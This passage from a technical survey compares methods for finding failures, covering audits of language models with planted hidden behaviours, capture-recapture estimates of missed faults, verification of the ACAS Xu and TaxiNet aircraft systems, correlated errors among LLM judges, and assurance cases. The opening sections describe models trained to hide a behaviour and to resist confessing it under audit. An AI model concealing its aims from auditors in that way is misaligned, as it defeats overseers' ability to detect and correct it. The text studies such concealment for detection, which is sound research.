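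An internal tool can therefore appear useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong and colleagues recommend comparing every internal tool with a questioner who has the same transcript and budget. Their task favours the auditor, because the rules are short and the ten facts have names. The small gains even on this task suggest that these tools would struggle with a realistic hidden aim.

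### How the planting affects the score

In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. This gap of 29 percentage points is larger than the 22.5 points by which the best tool improved on ordinary conversation. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess it. Nobody knows which type is closer to a model that acquires a hidden aim by accident.

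Planting a behaviour may make it too easy to find. Developers usually train a model organism on a small set of data about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that simple comparisons of internal activity before and after training can reveal that subject. But auditors of a new model may have no earlier version to compare it with, and the aim they are looking for may come from scattered parts of a huge training set.

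In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, including a preference for Italian food, in two small language models. A habit that appears more often is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until most versions showed a given habit at about the same rate. Four tools that examine a model's internals still gave very different results for different versions. Mixing the habit into the model's original training data, which is more like how natural habits arise, often made it harder to find. Habits that a model had learned by imitating another model organism were generally much harder still to find.

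Planting a failure can also damage a model in ways that make auditing harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* that had learned no explanation. These scored 14% lower in ordinary conversation than the model they came from. When the researchers retrained them with a less damaging method, the models that regained the most general ability also showed the largest gains from the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into words. Some of the tool's poor results may therefore be due to damage to the models.

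The effect of the damage differs between behaviours, so no single correction would remove it. Wang and colleagues trained 163 versions of a language model to show a bias about patients' sex, age or race in medical questions. An internal tool detected more of the racial bias in versions that kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the sex bias in versions that kept more conversational ability (−0.40). The team acknowledges that these are only correlations. Auditors without internal access did best when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, which might not happen if a model had a concealed aim.

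A method's score on planted behaviours is weak evidence about how well it finds natural ones unless the score holds across several ways of planting. Failure on an easy model organism is more informative, because a tool that misses an obvious planted aim is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. Even this inference requires evidence that the planting did not damage the model.

### Estimating failures that nobody planted

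Even without planting failures, two teams can also estimate how many they have both missed. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also applied it to faults in large programs.

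Suppose one team finds 30 failures in a vehicle detector, another finds 20, and 12 are common to both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all failures, its 20 failures imply a total of 50. In general, the estimate is

(failures found by team 1 × failures found by team 2) / failures found by both.

Together, the teams have seen 38 different failures (30 + 20 − 12), so an estimated 12 remain unseen. With such small numbers, the estimate has a standard error of about 7. Allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from 38, the number already seen, to about 64.

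The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally likely to appear on a team's list. If both teams tend to miss the same failures, the estimate is too low. Suppose the detector also has 30 failures on camouflaged vehicles, and neither team has any images of camouflage. The two lists and the estimate of 50 stay the same, but the true total is 80, with 42 unseen.

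The estimate can be far too low even if each team has some chance of finding every failure. Suppose a system has 20 easy failures, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. On average, each team finds 26 failures, and about 17 are common to both, so the estimated total is about 40. Together the teams have found 35 different failures, so they would conclude that about five remain, when the true number is 65. Their lists overlap mainly because both teams found the easy failures, but the formula gives a low estimate of what remains when the lists overlap this much.

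The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide the work. If one tests mostly by day and the other mostly at night, for example, they will find few of the same failures. If they find none in common, the formula gives no answer.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models that allow for some bugs being harder to find than others, some testers being better than others, or both. These models need more testers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. But if all the inspectors share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot reveal how many failures lie in it, because those failures appear on no one's list.

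With learned systems, the estimate also depends on how the teams group failing images by cause. If a stricter grouping leaves each team's total unchanged but reduces the number of failures found by both teams from 12 to 6, the estimate rises from 50 to 100. The teams should agree on the grouping rule before they compare their lists.

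## Comparing methods on the same real system

In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Drusinsky and colleagues (2004) gave four two-person teams at NASA the control program of an experimental Mars rover and asked each team to look for bugs with a different method. Neither that program nor the control code of BERT 2, the robot in a second comparison, contained a trained model. Both comparisons show how methods and their users perform on conventional software, which may differ from how they perform on a neural network. Researchers have also applied several methods to each of two learned aircraft systems, one for avoiding collisions and one for taxiing, but in separate studies.

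### Four methods on a Mars rover

The rover's program carries out plans, such as finishing one drive and starting another within ten seconds. Parts of the program, called threads, run at the same time and share data, which can cause two kinds of timing bug. In a deadlock, threads wait for each other forever. In a data race, two threads use the same variable at once and at least one changes it. The program can also carry out a plan wrongly for reasons unrelated to timing.

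Brat and colleagues took bugs of all three kinds from the developers' repair records and put them back into the program, and ten of these were usable. The bugs were realistic, but using them favoured ordinary testing, because bugs that developers have already found are likely to be the easiest for such testing to detect. The teams received three successive versions of the program and had 16 hours for each.

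The testing team ran plans and compared the rover's actions with what the plans required. A second team used Java PathFinder, a model checker that explores the different orders in which threads can run. A third used runtime analysis, mainly with JPaX, a tool that records a single run and looks for signs that another run could fail. For example, if one thread locks resource A and then B, while another locks B and then A, JPaX reports a possible deadlock even if the recorded run ended normally. The table shows the results for four of the planted timing bugs.

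| Planted bug | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtle deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found in the last version |

JPaX could not have found the complex deadlock, because it detects only deadlocks caused by lock order. The model-checking team found the data race late in the experiment because it had not looked for races earlier. Testing also did worse than model checking on plan errors, missing two that malformed plans would have triggered. The testers had set out to write such plans but had not worked through the combinations systematically.

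Some of these differences come from the people rather than the tools. The runtime team found the most plan errors, but often by reading the program's printed output, as the testers did. One member became so good at finding bugs by reading the code that their understanding of it rivalled the developer's. The model-checking team lost time to mistakes in the materials it received. One of these, in a program that generates plans, hid a plan error until the last version.

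The ranking might also have changed if the comparison had included the 18 bugs that the teams reported but nobody had planted. Model checking, which did well on the planted bugs, found only two of these, while testing and runtime analysis each found many, mostly different ones. Brat and colleagues excluded all 18 because they could not tell whether some were different symptoms of the same bug.

Testing produced two false alarms and runtime analysis produced one. Model checking produced more at first, partly because the team's initial, simplified treatment of time allowed impossible runs. The number fell as the team learned the code and built a better model, so a single short trial would have made model checking look worse than it was.

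A fourth team used PolySpace, a static analyser, which examines code without running it. The team analysed a translation of the program into another language and looked for different errors, so its results are not comparable with the others. But its results do support Pezzè and Young's concern about long lists of supposed faults. The tool marked so many operations as possibly unsafe that the team overlooked some obvious errors and reported many spurious ones. While sorting through the warnings, the team also read the code closely and found four real errors of a kind the tool does not detect.

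Brat and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise. They had only two people per method and assigned them by expertise instead of at random. Some of the experimenters had helped to develop Java PathFinder and JPaX. Even this small experiment took about one person-year to prepare, run and interpret. The testers missed timing bugs that the specialised tools found. This is the experiment's most convincing result, because the choice of planted bugs should have helped the testers.

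### Three estimates for one robot

In the BERT 2 study, Webster and colleagues applied three methods to a robot that picks up a table leg and hands it to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed for use in a factory, or at least 60% for use in a laboratory.

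The first estimates of the success rate differed widely. Probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance of an outcome over every possible run of a formal model, gave 99.9995%. A simulator running the robot's real control code gave 80 successes in 100 attempts. Trials with ten volunteers, ten attempts each, gave 88 in 100. An engineer who used only the formal model would have accepted the robot for the factory. The trials rule out acceptance, because even the upper end of their 95% confidence interval is about 94%.

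The formal model left out the possibility of the robot dropping the object. The simulator included it but overstated it, with the grip failing in 20% of attempts. When the team had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, its grip failed three times. The simulator also produced none of the sensor failures that caused most of the failed handovers in the trials. Its total of 80% was therefore close to the real figure partly because one error offset another.

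The team revised the simulator with more realistic weights, materials and motor limits. They made the simulated tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of readings, matching the rate of location failures in the trials. They also lowered the simulated person's minimum pulling force by trial and error, from 5 newtons to 1, until the robot missed the pull about as often as in the trials. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

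One of those 500 runs exposed a crash in the control code, which had no way to recover when the robot's motion-planning program failed to respond in time. If the crash happens once in 500 attempts, 100 trials have an 18% chance of showing it. The crash may also never happen on the real robot, because the load on the simulation computer could have caused the delay.

The formal model was harder to correct. In it, each sensor was right 95% of the time and could take new readings until all three gave the right answer or 100 seconds had passed, so a wrong reading caused only a short delay. If a person pulled too gently, the real robot could miss it for the whole attempt, and further readings did not help. The table shows the predicted success rate after each change.

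| Change to the formal model | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9995% |
| Sensor error rates taken from the trials | 99.9995% |
| Only one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Grip failure in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| Software crash in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

Better data made no visible difference while the model assumed that repeated readings were independent. Dropping that assumption accounted for almost all of the correction. In the earlier examples of video frames and missed obstacles, the same assumption made failures look much rarer than they were.

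### Agreement before and after tuning

Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1%, for the three final figures. That range describes how closely the methods agree. The robot's actual success rate is less certain, because the trials alone are consistent with any rate from about 80% to 94%, and the other two figures depend on the trials.

The formal model's final result is the product of the probabilities that the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the software each work: 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998. The first three numbers come from the same 100 trials that the model is meant to confirm, so the result was almost bound to be close to 88%.

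If the simulator had given 88% before anyone adjusted it, the agreement would have been much better evidence. If a badly wrong simulator were equally likely to give any figure from 70% to 100%, it would come within one percentage point of 88% about one time in 15. After tuning, a wrong simulator would give the right total almost every time, so the agreement hardly helps to tell a good simulator from a bad one.

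Schwammberger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two meanings of "corroborate". They read the BERT 2 study in the everyday sense, in which two pieces of evidence corroborate each other if they are consistent. For the philosopher Karl Popper, a claim is corroborated when somebody has tried to prove it false and failed. The BERT 2 volunteers had all practised until they completed three handovers in a row. The team could have met Popper's stricter standard by leaving the tuned models unchanged, predicting the success rate for people who had not practised, and then running trials with them.

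The early disagreements were more informative than the final agreement because they led the team to the missing grip failures and the mistaken assumption about sensors. The methods also differed in which requirements they could check. The formal model did not represent speed, so it could not reveal that the robot moved too fast when it reset itself, which happened in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The simulator never brought the person within 10 centimetres of the robot, so it could not test the speed limit for close contact. The robot met that limit in all 90 trials that tested it.

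### Checking single decisions in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It gives one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no avoiding turn is needed. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes an alternative design that uses 45 neural networks, which together need only about 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

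*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for networks of this kind and tried it on ten properties of ACAS Xu. One property requires the system to order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The verifier proved most of the properties and found a counterexample to at least one. This was an advance on sampling because each proof covered a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds.

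*DeepSafe* (2017) used Reluplex to look for inconsistent advice in one of the networks. It grouped more than 2.6 million inputs with known correct answers into clusters that share an answer, then checked whether the network gave that answer throughout the region around each cluster. Reluplex found wrong answers in six clusters. Specialists in the system judged these to be borderline cases of little importance. For instance, if a weak left turn and a strong left turn are almost equally good, the exact boundary between them may not matter.

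Verifiers have since become much better, and some now settle every ACAS Xu problem in the annual competition. But these properties cover one decision at a time, and a collision depends on a sequence of decisions. A network can correctly order a left turn now and reverse it three seconds later. The properties also leave out how the aircraft moves, so they cannot show whether a correct turn comes early enough to prevent a collision.

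### Simulated encounters and stress testing

Engineers had assessed the risk of collision by simulating 1.5 million encounters, with manoeuvres drawn from models of real air traffic and errors in the sensors. For the neural networks, the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 10,000. This figure describes the whole system and does not show whether the networks or the sensor errors caused a particular near collision.

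In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype from the wider ACAS X family by searching for the most likely near collisions. Their search found near collisions more readily than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more probable. These near collisions are relevant to real aircraft if the model of how aircraft and pilots behave gives the right probabilities. The results do not carry over to the ACAS Xu networks, which are a different system and could have added errors of their own.

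Other researchers tried to prove that whole encounters were safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did so for two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which imitate early versions of the ACAS X family. One analysis of HorizontalCAS fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 61 and 56 metres per second and took 227 hours of processor time. Other studies analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves, but only for small sets of starting positions. None of these proofs covered the full range of speeds for which the designers had trained the networks.

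### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, aimed to cover that full range. They made the task easy for the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every instruction immediately and exactly. Neither the weather nor the pilot can therefore explain a failure under these conditions.

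Their method works backwards from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 152 metres apart.

1. Divide the near collisions into small sets by position, speed, heading and previous instruction. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Within that second the rate of turn is constant, so the motion follows a linear equation with a matrix A. Multiplying the set by e^(−A) gives the earlier states exactly.
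3. Round the earlier states to the points of a grid and run the networks on each point. Keep only the states in which the networks would have given the instruction that leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart, where the system starts to operate.

If no path reaches the starting distance, the system is safe when its inputs are rounded this way. If a path does reach it, the analyst replays the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the replay is safe, she makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually ends in either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample. The method only has to run the networks, so it works for any type of layer, but it is practical only for systems with few inputs.

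The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collision also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest increasing the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

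In another, more worrying encounter, the intruder was coming from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed the point where its numerical value jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, so the network's input changed sharply even though the intruder's direction had barely changed.

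The second encounter also shows a weakness in how engineers often score such systems, by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. Suppose 100 encounters in a test would end in a near collision without it. If the system prevents 95 of these and causes 5 new ones, it cuts the total from 100 to 10. That is an excellent score, but it doesn't show that five of the remaining ten encounters would have been safe without the system.

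### What random simulation would have found

To compare their method with random testing, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each under the same ideal assumptions. They drew speeds and angles evenly from the full range. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, batches averaged 17 near collisions, or about 1 in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none.

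Random simulation therefore showed that the system could fail, but almost all the failures it found involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder.

| | Most extreme case in 150 million simulations | Case found by working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 138 m/s | 269 m/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, different altitudes | 105 m/s | 294 m/s |
| Slowest intruder | 283 m/s | 119 m/s |

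An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe for any aircraft faster than 140 metres per second, but the backward search found collisions at twice that speed. However, the simulations drew speeds evenly, which does not match real traffic, so neither the simulated failure rate nor these extreme cases show how often an aircraft would be in danger.

For one range of speeds, 305 to 366 metres per second, Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system avoids every near collision the method checks for. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It has limited practical use because those speeds are faster than an airliner's and few unmanned aircraft reach them. It also applies to the rounded system, not the original. In addition, the method checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 305 metres per second,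 get 610 metres closer between checks. The danger zone is only about 305 metres across, so the method could miss them passing through it. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

Unlike the borderline cases from 2017, these failures would matter to an aircraft because they end in a near collision even when everything else works perfectly. But they are failures of an early prototype, and some may come from the original table or the limited range of the system rather than errors in the networks.

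### Taxiing by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Bak and Tran divided all the possible inputs of ACAS Xu into a grid, but nobody can do this for TaxiNet because its input is an image.

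Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, used a flight simulator to search for failures. Their toolkit, VerifAI, varied conditions such as the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position, and looked for runs that violated a specification. It found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line, and some in which it left the runway. The team traced these failures to several causes and removed some of them by retraining the network. A test on separate images could have revealed large errors in the network's estimates, but not which errors would take the aircraft off the runway. The search depended on the simulator's images being realistic, and it could not find failures caused by conditions that the team did not vary.

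In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer searched for the most likely sequence of small image disturbances that would make the aircraft fail. They searched for sequences because small errors can add up over many images. Their method found more likely sequences than simpler searches did, and the results pointed to an understandable cause. Whether such a failure matters to a real aircraft depends on how well the assumed disturbances match those of a real camera.

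In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate the runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers representing other variation. They joined this generator to the steering network to form a single network with few enough inputs for existing closed-loop verifiers to handle. They then proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre.

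This proof does not contradict the runway departures that Fremont and colleagues found, because it covers only images that the generator can produce, as do the proofs about generated road scenes. The studies also did not all use the same version of the network. Katz and colleagues measured how much of the range of plausible images their generator covered, which gives some idea of what the proof leaves out, but only relative to the images they had collected.

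The fourth study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), estimated probabilities instead. The team replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network gives each answer in each situation, measured on a set of images. For example, when the aircraft is left of the centre line, the table might give a 95% chance of the answer "left", 4% of "centre" and 1% of "right". A probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. The team also found that screening the network's answers during operation made the system safer.

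This method can handle a network of any size, and its result is closer to what an operator needs than a list of counterexamples. But if the model draws a new error at each step, it makes the same assumption that misled the BERT 2 team, and the aircraft may leave the taxiway much more often than the model predicts.

The table sets out the results for both aircraft systems.

| Method | Finding | Blind spot |
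|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: verifying single decisions | Proofs of most properties, some wrong answers of little importance | Sequences of decisions, motion of the aircraft |
| ACAS Xu: random encounters | Near collisions, mostly with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder | Rarer combinations of speeds |
| ACAS X family: stress testing | Likely near collisions in a related prototype | Errors specific to the ACAS Xu networks |
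| ACAS Xu: working backwards | Collisions under ideal conditions, one of which the system itself caused | Manoeuvring intruders, sensor errors, the time between checks |
| TaxiNet: search with VerifAI | Conditions in which the aircraft leaves the runway | Conditions that the team did not vary |
| TaxiNet: stress testing | Likely sequences of image disturbances that cause failure | Other kinds of change to the image |
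| TaxiNet: proof with generated images | The aircraft stays on the runway | Images that the generator cannot draw |
| TaxiNet: probabilistic analysis | Chance of leaving the taxiway, benefit of screening answers | Errors that persist from one image to the next |

### Why these cases do not rank the methods

The order of the studies favors later methods. By the time Bak and Tran began, researchers had worked on the ACAS Xu networks for about five years and had published their properties, their equations of motion and several partial analyses. Bak and Tran also had a server with 128 virtual processors. A team that applied Reluplex in 2017 lacked this knowledge and equipment, so the difference in findings cannot be attributed to the methods alone.

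Only Bak and Tran's comparison with random simulation used the same networks and assumptions for both methods, and random simulation was a weak baseline. They drew encounters evenly from the whole range and did not steer the simulations towards a collision. Stress testing the same networks might have found the encounters between fast aircraft and slow intruders that random simulation missed. Bak and Tran also ran both methods themselves, and they had designed one of them.

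The teams also had different aims. Fremont and colleagues wanted to find and repair failures, while Katz and colleagues wanted a proof, so each team chose the version of the problem that suited its method. A study that finds a dramatic failure or completes a proof is also easier to publish than one that does neither. The published cases can show that a method can find a certain kind of failure, but not how often it would do so on other systems.

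## What combining methods adds

The methods that researchers tried on ACAS Xu and TaxiNet missed different faults, so a team that used several of them would probably find more than a team that used one. A second method adds less when it misses the same faults as the first.

### Faults that both methods miss

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, describe this with a simple model. Method A misses fault i with probability a(i), and method B misses it with probability b(i). For any given fault, one method's result does not affect the other's, so both miss it with probability a(i) × b(i). Averaged over all faults,

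chance that both miss = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the faults that A misses, and negative if B tends to catch them.

Suppose methods A and B each find half of all faults. With zero covariance, 25% of faults escape both. Now suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each method finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Then 1% of the easy faults and 81% of the hard ones escape both, or 41% overall. If instead the faults that are easy for A are hard for B, and vice versa, only 9% (0.1 × 0.9) escape both.

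A weaker method can therefore add more than a stronger one. In the table, the team is choosing a second method to combine with method A, which finds 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones.

| Second method | Share it finds alone | Share that it and A both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of A | 50% | 41% |
| Stronger but similar (95% of easy, 20% of hard) | 57.5% | 36% |
| Weaker but different (10% of easy, 60% of hard) | 35% | 22.5% |

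Repeating a method never does better than independence predicts, because the covariance of a with itself is a variance, which cannot be negative. A fault that survives one run is probably hard for that method to find, so it will probably survive the next. If a verifier always gives the same answer to the same problem, a second run adds nothing. Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two runs of A would leave as many faults as two runs of B, one run of each leaves no more faults than either pair.

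Predicting reliability instead of the number of faults requires weighting each fault by how often it causes a failure. The formula is the same, but the covariance may change. Two methods may find mostly different faults and still both miss the one that causes most failures.

### A measured case

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling programs. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. The final data came from 27 checkers and 36 testers, who worked separately on two programs with eight planted faults each. The table gives the share of faults missed. The figures for pairs are calculated from the individual results.

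| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, using the covariance | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs. On program 2 it did better than it would have if the two methods missed faults independently, partly because of faults like one that 94% of testers missed but only 15% of checkers missed. On program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did better than two checkers. The covariance changed sign between two similar programs, so an estimate from one program with eight faults is a poor guide to the next.

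Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating miss rates for classes of fault, because classes recur more often than individual faults. Checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved a train's "subroute" and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. If half of a new program's faults were of the subroute type, these averages imply that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults, and a tester and a checker would miss slightly more, 19.4%. But miss rates also vary within each class, and averaging them makes repeating a method look better than it is. The miss rates for individual faults imply that two testers would miss about 23%, and a tester and a checker about 19%.

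### Covariance in learned systems

Few studies of learned systems report the miss rates of two methods for each kind of fault. The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues allow a rough calculation for two hidden behaviours. The auditing agent missed excessive deference in 73% of audits by ordinary conversation and 36% of audits with Petri's summaries. It missed a concern for animal welfare in 6% and 42%, respectively. If these were the only two behaviours, two conversation audits would both miss the behaviour 27% of the time, two Petri audits 15.4%, and one of each 14.5%. The mixed pair does slightly better than the 15.6% expected if the methods' misses were independent, but less than a percentage point better than two Petri audits. Across all 14 behaviours in the study, the covariance between the methods' miss rates could be positive or negative.

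There is more evidence on language models that judge which of two answers is better. These judges serve as oracles, so an error they share can hide a failure from every test that relies on them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on questions with trusted answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made by pairing each of five small open models with two prompt styles. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By their formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the number of judges, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

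More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64%. With a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 4.8%. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors occurred 7.7 times as often as they would if the judges' errors were independent.

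Using judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture. But among the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A different kind of automated judge may not be independent either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

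Weaker judges made different errors from stronger ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, although the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, because weak judges in a vote can overrule good ones. In a search for failures, by contrast, one confirmed counterexample is enough to establish a failure, no matter how many other methods found nothing. Adding a weak method then uses only its share of the budget and the time spent on its false alarms.

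Retraining can change which failures two methods or components share. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a network that classified communication sessions as clean or as attacks. Retraining raised its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. An accuracy of 99% means about 1,700 errors, so nearly half were new. Engineers who had chosen a second detector because it caught the old network's misses would have to check whether it also caught the new ones.

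### How an assurance case joins unlike evidence

The covariance formula requires miss rates for the same set of faults, so it cannot combine a proof about small changes to an image with ten track trials and a code review. To combine such evidence, engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes the parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is something like a test result or a formal analysis, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A broad claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague to test, so the team preparing the case makes it more precise and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

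Suppose an army wants to use a vehicle detector on a reconnaissance drone and claims that the detector misses at most one vehicle in 100 by day. One supporting claim is that the detector achieves this on a set of recorded images, and 299 independent trials without a miss would be evidence for it. Another is that the images resemble what the drone will see, which flights might show but the trials cannot. A third is that the software on the drone gives the same answers as the software in the laboratory. If the team replaces some flights with simulation, it must add a claim that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. Writing the argument down shows which claims have no evidence, even if the team has thousands of test results for the others.

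The case also records doubts, called defeaters. For example, there may be no test image of a vehicle under a tarpaulin. The team can test such images, restrict the detector's use, or show that the doubt is unfounded. If it can do none of these, whoever approves the system must decide whether to accept the doubt. In another report from the project that studied retraining, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend using the assurance case to decide what each method is for. They also warn against assuming that failures are independent.

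In 2021, the University of York published guidance called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It takes developers through six stages, from defining the scope of the safety claim to deployment, and provides an argument pattern for each. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK.

Assurance 2.0 focuses on the quality of the argument. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires a comprehensive search for defeaters. One way to search is to write a countercase, a full assurance case for the opposite conclusion. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the later form of the method favors deductive arguments, in which the supporting claims, if true, guarantee the conclusion. It also uses "confirmation measures" to judge the strength of evidence.

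One way to judge the strength of evidence is to compare how probable it would be if the claim were true and if the claim were false. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials, while one that fails once in 100 has a 5% chance. Passing is about 15 times as likely for the better system, so a pass is useful evidence. The agreement between the trials and the tuned models in the BERT 2 study was much weaker evidence.

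### Confirmation bias and numerical confidence

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. The Assurance 2.0 manifesto accepts this as a natural concern. It considers outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they usually review the case only periodically, mostly near the end, whereas the case's writers can search for defeaters throughout.

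Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All had used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One described a company that had written safety cases for several releases of a product. When it first searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and a fresh review without defeaters might have found some of the same problems. But it shows that a team can write several cases for a product and still overlook serious faults.

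The search for defeaters has no clear stopping point. Some methods score a case by the share of its recorded doubts that the team has resolved, such as 40 out of 42. The team can raise that score by adding doubts that are easy to answer, and a doubt nobody thought of does not affect it. Members of one team are also likely to overlook the same doubts, so an outsider who knows less about the system may help more than another designer would.

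Other methods assign a probability to each piece of the argument and calculate a confidence for the whole. Of the 19 practitioners, 13 viewed such calculations negatively and only two had used them on a real system. Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of these methods, mostly without success, and found some of the results implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help justify fielding a critical system.

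Dependence between claims is one reason the numbers are hard to trust. Suppose a conclusion requires 20 supporting claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 36% if the claims are independent, but 95% if they all depend on the same assumption and are true or false together. An assessor who cannot say how the claims depend on each other could report either figure. Some methods also require several numbers for each element of a case, and one large industrial case had about 500 elements.

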